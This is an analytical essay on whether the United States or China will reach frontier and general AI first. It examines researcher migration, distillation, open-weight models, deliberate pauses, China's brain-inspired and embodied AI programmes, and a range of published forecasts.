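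The figures are 12-month rolling averages. If they count people per month, the net gain was about 3,900 people a year at the 2022 peak, or just under 2 percent of the American stock, and about 310 a year in 2025, or 0.14 percent. Losing that gain for a year or two would hardly change who can build frontier models in 2027. Losing it for twenty years could matter a great deal, because today's doctoral students will be the senior researchers of the 2040s.

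Most Chinese-educated researchers already working in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions and looked them up again in 2025. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, whose company later released Kimi K3. If one of those ten people founds a leading laboratory, the 10 percent loss is a poor measure of the effect on the race.

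A Hoover Institution (2026) study of DeepSeek's staff seems to contradict this finding. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, examined the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 percent ended up in China. But the sample consists largely of people who had returned or would return, because those who went to America and stayed would rarely appear on a DeepSeek paper. It therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all Chinese researchers in the United States go home. Sheehan and Zhuang's method is better for that, because they chose people before knowing where they would go.

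The Hoover study gives better evidence of where DeepSeek's researchers gained their skills. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had some American affiliation. The first version of Johnston and Zegart's study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of those with American ties had spent only a year in the United States. China can evidently train people to build near-frontier models without sending them abroad, although they still learned from foreign research.

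### What turns researchers into frontier models

Europe has plenty of AI researchers but hardly any frontier models, so it must have too little of something else needed to build them. Ten European countries in Stanford HAI's data, including Britain and Switzerland, together have about 165,000 AI authors and inventors, three-quarters of the American number. Switzerland has 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

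Large companies willing to lose money for years are probably the most important part. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of about £477 million, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Few European technology companies could have carried such losses. A government could have, but it would have had to justify the spending to voters who knew DeepMind mainly for its Go-playing program.

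Somebody has to keep working on a method before a company can fund it. Hinton's fellowship let him pursue an approach that most experts rejected. A funding system that relied on the average opinion of the field in 1995 would have stopped supporting him. His account in The Varsity's *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013) suggests that he kept his freedom at Google, where he and his students could work on whatever they liked and publish it. Europe and Canada have been quite good at supporting methods before companies fund them, and the United States has been better at the expensive stage that follows.

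People also have to move easily between universities and companies. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are now professors and 41 work for companies. Many of those at companies were at universities in 2019. California law also voids most non-compete agreements, so an engineer can leave one laboratory for a rival. This spreads knowledge among American firms, though the firm that funded it loses some of the benefit.

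The last condition is immigration, because two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers started out in other countries. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, calls openness the American system's competitive edge and argues that recent policy has narrowed it. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Google or OpenAI can pay that for a top researcher, but a start-up or a university will find it harder.

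China has tried to benefit by offering a new visa for scientists and generous grants, with poor results so far. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey. Europe is in the weakest position, since it kept only 60 percent of its talent, and ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top ranks of employers.

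### The case for China's system

China can do without immigrants if it trains enough people at home. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. A state that plans over decades can raise such numbers while also building power stations and data centres.

In the article translated by Sinification, Huang Ping argues that the contest has reached a stalemate in which resilience matters more than breakthroughs. He thinks China should aim for rough parity by keeping up in the most urgent areas, and rely on its huge market, complete supply chains and enterprising local governments. He also warns against trying to make everything at home, because a country whose strength is selling products needs open markets.

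This is a good strategy for staying close behind, and a seven-month lag is small. If American progress stopped for any reason, a country with plenty of engineers and electricity could overtake the United States. But Huang's strategy leaves the breakthroughs to others, so by itself it gives no reason to expect China to be first. Judging by the best-known laboratories, the state also seems to deserve less credit than the strategy implies, since a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early models and Moonshot's founder trained in Pittsburgh. The state's clearest contribution was the universities that educated the laboratories' staff.

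### How results leak

Results once spread mainly through publication, which Min and colleagues credit with helping China catch up. Developers have since shared less of their work. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open for 4.

Open-weight models now carry some of the knowledge that papers used to carry across borders, in both directions. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen because these models are good and cheap. Anyone can run such a model, adapt it and study its structure, but the weights don't show how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed.

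That kind of knowledge moves with people. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Such a researcher can save a new employer months of computing time by telling it which approaches aren't worth trying. Visa rules and security reviews are now slowing this movement. "What stops moving is the tacit layer", said Li, an analyst at RSIS, a research school in Singapore, in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). If so, American restrictions may protect the US lead a little while also cutting off the supply of people who created it.

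Distillation can carry knowledge across borders even when no papers are published and no researchers move. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers can include worked reasoning or the steps of a long programming task, which would be expensive to produce in any other way. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own larger models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

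On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

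Both sides have an interest in their version, and no public evidence settles the matter. By a rough calculation based on computing power alone, China should be about 16 months behind, but the actual lag has been about seven. For the American claim to hold, distillation would have to explain most of the nine-month difference, which means saving Chinese developers around five months or more. Published research, hiring and everything Chinese engineers worked out for themselves would have to account for the rest. This is possible, but DeepSeek's published methods for cutting training costs are a reason to think that home-grown improvements explain a good part of the difference.

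A company can only distill a model that somebody else has already built and made available. Published papers and open weights have the same limit, so all three help a follower stay close but can't easily put it in front. Hiring and theft, however, can transfer a method before any model uses it. The third premise therefore fails over the decades between basic research and its use, as it did for Canada, but it may hold for the few months that would separate the first country from the second.

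### Slowing down on purpose

The leading companies may also choose to wait. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

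If an American company keeps its best model private but continues its research, Chinese developers have nothing new to distil, and the real gap between the two countries probably grows, even though public rankings would show it shrinking. If the company stops training better models, the real gap shrinks too.

Suppose China is eight months behind and every leading American laboratory stops for a year. If Chinese developers continue at the same pace, they will be four months ahead when the Americans start again. But if half of their progress depends on learning from new American models, they will make only six months' progress in that year and will still be two months behind. So the risk of a pause for the leader also depends on how much followers learn from it. In either case, the two countries' positions in genetics, neuroscience, nanotechnology and AI research could stay the same.

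Governments could also impose a delay through licensing, safety tests or a treaty. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, with human oversight and independent checks. It does not propose a pause, but strict checks could have a similar effect. If only one country applied them, it would lose some of its lead. If both the United States and China did, their relative positions might not change at first, but the delay would give China's larger number of graduates and its lead in published research more time to have an effect.

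## Forecasts of which country will be first

A long delay would also give other approaches to AI time to mature, and the best current version of the enabling-fields argument relies on one of those approaches succeeding. In it, William Hannas (a former CIA specialist on China), Huey-Meei Chang and their colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, argue that American companies have bet almost everything on large language models. China's government also funds brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which learns by acting on its surroundings through a robot or in a simulation. In their view, if language models stop improving before they reach general intelligence, China will already be working on other methods, and the United States will have to start late.

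*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) concludes only that the difference in research "may give China an advantage", and that a state-directed strategy may work better than a profit-driven one, all other things being equal. Its case is narrower than the original argument. Neuroscience is a large part of it, but it hardly mentions genetics or nanotechnology and discusses robotics instead.

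### Plans, institutes and papers

China's interest in brain science is older than its AI policy. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang) reports that the government listed brain science and cognition among its top research priorities in 2006 and approved the 15-year China Brain Project in 2016. The 2017 national AI plan uses the word "brain" 27 times, and two of its eight priorities in basic theory concern brain-inspired computing and the combination of human and machine intelligence. Official support for embodied AI came later. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces it from a Beijing city policy of May 2023 to the premier's annual report in March 2025 and a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that October.

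Two Beijing institutes are especially prominent. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), names three paths to general AI: large models built on data and computing power, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and brain emulation. Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, to run the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city and the science ministry set up in 2020. Zhu says making existing models larger cannot produce general AI because they lack a cognitive architecture and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. He compares China's achievements in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon.

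*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to apply these ideas to a whole city. In 2021, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, the technology company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into Wuhan's industry. The next year, Peking University opened an institute there, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that draws on data about real individuals, groups and public services. Its developers want it to help officials govern, and expect AI to become more general by learning from so much human activity.

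For the January 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues also searched for scientific papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78 and discarded 15 as off topic. An expert read the other 63 and picked out 24 as examples of research on weaknesses that keep language models from becoming general AI.

### What the documents can show

These documents are good evidence of intentions, because governments rarely keep up plans, grants and institutes for almost twenty years without some real interest. They are weaker evidence that China has turned away from language models. Four of the five items in the relevant part of Beijing's 2023 policy are about large models, and the fifth covers both brain-inspired and embodied AI. Tang Jie, whom Hannas and colleagues quote on the need for embodiment, founded Zhipu, one of China's leading developers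 of language models. He also co-authored one of the 24 papers with Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. Of the 24 papers, only three have "brain-inspired" in their titles, and six have Zhu as an author.

The review also lacks a comparison group, so it can't show that Chinese researchers are more sceptical than American ones. A similar search for American authors would have found plenty of critics too, and the review itself begins with Western critics. CSET collected 850 papers by hand for an earlier study, *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), and acknowledged that they did not represent Chinese AI research in general. The researchers had excluded thousands of papers on routine uses such as self-driving cars.

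The documents contain less information about spending. Hannas and Chang report that a "brain intelligence" park near Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion, with $2.85 billion more promised in 2020. The total is almost six times what China planned to spend on its national Brain Project from 2021 to 2025. Either the park's budget covered much besides brain research, or much of it was only a target. Hannas and Chang warn that China's research budgets are of little use for comparing countries, because they leave out what China gains by acquiring foreign technology. The best-known defenders of the argument therefore don't accept national investment as a measure of progress.

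The evidence of results is the weakest. Wuhan expected its computing centres to reach 30 exaflops (30 quintillion calculations a second) in 2025, which Hannas and colleagues call the highest concentration in any Chinese city. An H100 chip does about one quadrillion calculations a second at the precision usual in AI training, so if Wuhan measured at the same precision, its total equals roughly 30,000 H100s, less than 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time. Tsinghua University, the leading Chinese institution for research on embodied AI, published 43 papers on the subject in almost four years.

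*China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found no sign that a breakthrough was imminent. Five years later, Hannas and colleagues cautioned that open sources give only "a fractional view" of China's progress, and that research on embodiment might lead only to better robots.

They compare China's strategy to its success with solar panels, of which it now makes at least 75 percent. But Bell Labs in the United States built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. As with batteries, state investment made China the leading manufacturer of a technology invented elsewhere.

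### Whether language models have stalled

Language models were still improving in December 2026. Mathematical reasoning, which Zhu thought they lacked, had become one of their strengths. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem by finding a particular kind of fast algorithm for working out the cheapest way to connect a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries.

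The models have also begun to do AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate doubled in seven months, so the method has not reached its limit.

Hannas and colleagues could reply that today's systems are no longer pure language models. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and let them use tools. The critics may have been right that more text and larger networks would not be enough. But American companies quickly added the other methods themselves, which counts against the claim that they would be badly placed to change course.

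The objection about physical experience is harder to answer. A computer can check a proof or a program quickly, so a model can practise on millions of them. A robot learning to fold shirts can practise only as fast as it can physically handle them, and a simulation may model the cloth inaccurately. Continual learning is a related difficulty, since a model that learns something new can lose what it learned before. Both difficulties matter for transformative AI because much paid work is physical and scientists have to run experiments.

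Even if transformative AI turns out to require physical experience, China won't necessarily be first. Its manufacturing is an advantage, and one company, Unitree, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) credits American companies with the best self-driving cars and the best AI models for robots. China's humanoid robots still depend on the American company Nvidia for chips and software, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. If transformative AI instead required advances in neuroscience, the United States would not obviously be behind, since its national brain programme has been larger than China's.

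The probability of a stall therefore has to be high before the argument makes China the favourite. Suppose China's chance of being first is 20 percent if language models keep improving and 60 percent if they stall. With a probability *p* of a stall, its overall chance is

0.2 × (1 − *p*) + 0.6 × *p* = 0.2 + 0.4*p*

This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 0.75. If the probability of a stall is 15 percent, which seems high after the progress of 2026, China's chance is 26 percent. The other methods raise it by six percentage points, which is useful insurance for China but a poor basis for predicting that it will win.

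### Whether China is trying to be first

Some specialists think China isn't aiming for general AI. In testimony to the US Congress, published by Brookings, Chan said that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, health care and public services, and that the industry concentrates on cheap models, wide adoption and robots. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, both government policy and shortages in the industry pushed developers in this direction. The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers regard present methods as a promising step towards general AI, but probably not enough to reach it.

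Johnson (2025) disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. He points out that the 2017 plan already included theories of general AI, and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for "disruptive breakthroughs" in 2018. The government then backed BIGAI, and in August 2025 it issued an "AI+" plan with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson sees applying AI and pursuing general AI as parts of one strategy. CSET made a similar argument in response to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for concentrating on applications.

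Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for general AI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest aim. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian considers the modest reading safe for 2017 but not for the five-year plan of March 2026. That plan lists general-purpose models separately and calls for exploring paths to general AI. But its executive summary omits this goal, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", which seems about right. Johnson's case is weakest on the AI+ plan, since the passages he quotes are about spreading models and software agents through the economy, and he infers the connection to general AI himself.

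Companies' actions probably matter more than official goals. American laboratories expect to reach general AI by automating AI research, and Chinese laboratories are working on automating it too, without announcing it. Qian reports that the developer MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai said that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither described this as a step towards machines that improve themselves. A country could therefore reach general AI first even if its government was focused mainly on manufacturing.

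Qian also suggests that researchers' theories of intelligence reflect the resources their countries have. Chinese scientists short of chips have a reason to favour theories in which robots and real-world data matter more, while Americans with plenty of chips have a reason to favour theories that emphasise software. If so, agreement among many Chinese scientists on embodiment, or among American executives on scaling, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the members of each group share the same incentive.

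Others in China doubt that the state's methods suit the task. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game' China cannot afford*, Zhou (2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul its innovation system and that rigid bureaucratic targets stifle the breakthroughs it needs. Hannas and colleagues, by contrast, see the state's direction of research as an advantage.

### Forecasts based on computing power

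The best-known forecasts from people close to American laboratories leave out genetics, neuroscience and nanotechnology almost entirely. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued by extending two trends that general AI was plausible by 2027. The computing power used for the largest models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had an effect similar to another threefold increase, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year.

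Aschenbrenner expected American companies to arrive first, provided they kept their secrets. He thought China could catch up by stealing algorithms or finished models, and by building power stations and data centres faster. He thought a short lead would matter because AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and might compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one. At that speed, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. A lead of only months would then satisfy the third premise of the enabling-fields argument, that a lead lasts long enough to matter.

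*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, presents a similar but detailed scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, stays ahead because it has more chips. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its best developer is around six months behind in mid-2026. The Chinese government then merges its companies' research into a national project, and its spies steal OpenBrain's best model early in 2027. The scenario has two endings, depending on whether the Americans slow down for safety, but the United States gets superintelligence first in both.

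Both forecasts make the strong assumption that automated research would rapidly increase the leader's advantage. That advantage would grow much more slowly if AI sped up writing code but experiments still needed months of computing time. Ratios of computing power have so far exaggerated China's lag, so they seem more useful for judging which country is ahead than for measuring its lead.

### Forecasting questions

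Forecasting platforms ask volunteers related questions, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In late 2025, a small play-money market, *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, gave the United States 38 percent, China 22 percent, Singapore 6 percent and Britain 5 percent. Between the United States and China alone, the American share is 63 percent (38/60). The winner is the first country whose economy grows at a yearly rate of more than 30 percent, so a country could win with a system built elsewhere. The rule also favours small economies such as Ireland, whose GDP rose by about 25 percent in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets there on paper.

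The forecasting site Metaculus asks instead who will develop the first artificial general intelligence, a question that had 98 forecasters in 2026. The answer would still not settle which country was first if the developer were Google DeepMind. By late 2024, 69 forecasters on another Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, had put the chance of that group being part of a nationalised organisation at 12 percent. They evidently expected a government to be a customer or regulator rather than the developer.

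Two other Metaculus questions concern inputs to AI development. In late 2025, 122 forecasters expected the United States to have 64.4 percent of AI computing performance at the start of 2028. Only 11 answered the other question, and they expected China to produce 46.6 percent of high-impact AI papers in 2027. These forecasts favor China if research decides the race and the United States if computing power does, but they don't show which input matters.

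The site's forecasts of timing may be more useful. About 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, and their combined estimate in 2026 was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. If research leads take ten years to have an effect, China's present lead would take effect slightly after the central estimate. With a twenty-year delay, it would take effect after the whole range.

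Hannas and Chang also cite an expert survey, which asked about routes to general AI rather than which country would reach it first. Of the Chinese AI scientists surveyed, 74 percent believed that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI, as did 83 percent of the specialists in that field, though specialists usually believe in their own subject. They also expected it to take until after 2030.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

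Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt warned in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020) that China was on course to overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. They cited many indicators, several of which can be updated with later research and investment figures.

| Indicator | What Allison and Schmidt reported | Later position |
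|---|---|---|
| Most-cited 10 percent of AI papers | China about to take the lead | China well ahead |
| Skilled people | 185,000 computer science graduates a year in China, 65,000 in the United States | more leading AI researchers work in China (41 percent to 34) |
| Investment in AI companies | China 5 of every 10 venture dollars in 2018, United States 4 | American private investment 23 times China's in 2025 |
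| Computing power | 219 of the 500 fastest supercomputers in China, 116 in the United States | United States has about 75 percent of the power of known AI clusters, China 15 percent |

China kept gaining on measures of research and skill, while measures of money and computing power shifted sharply towards the United States. The strongest models came from the country with more money and computing power. Allison and Schmidt had written that "brain power matters more than computing power", which has proved the least accurate claim in their essay.

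The forecast can't be judged yet, because it was about applying AI during a decade that isn't over. It was that China's data and engineers would give it the advantage if the 2020s were a time of putting existing methods to use, and that America's star researchers would give it the advantage if new breakthroughs mattered most. Much of the progress that followed came from a third source, which was spending enormous sums to scale up a known method.

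Axios published two forecasts in 2017, and Bremmer's for the United States has so far done better than Moore's for China. The largest gains in AI also came without the new idea that Moore thought necessary. Hannas and Chang judged around 2021 that China was unlikely to reach general AI through brain-inspired research within five years, and they were right. They also thought general AI was possible in some form by the end of the decade, which still looks reasonable.

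*AI 2027* predicted the size of the gap well. China's lag in 2026 was close to the six months in the scenario. The scenario was less accurate about politics, since China had not merged its laboratories into one project by December, although state investors had bought a large stake in DeepSeek's second funding round. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027 can't be judged yet.

None of these forecasts has yet been more accurate than the simple rule that the leading country will stay ahead. In 2020, that rule would have picked the United States without any data on papers, graduates or supercomputers. It will have a better record than forecasts that China will overtake the United States until China does so.
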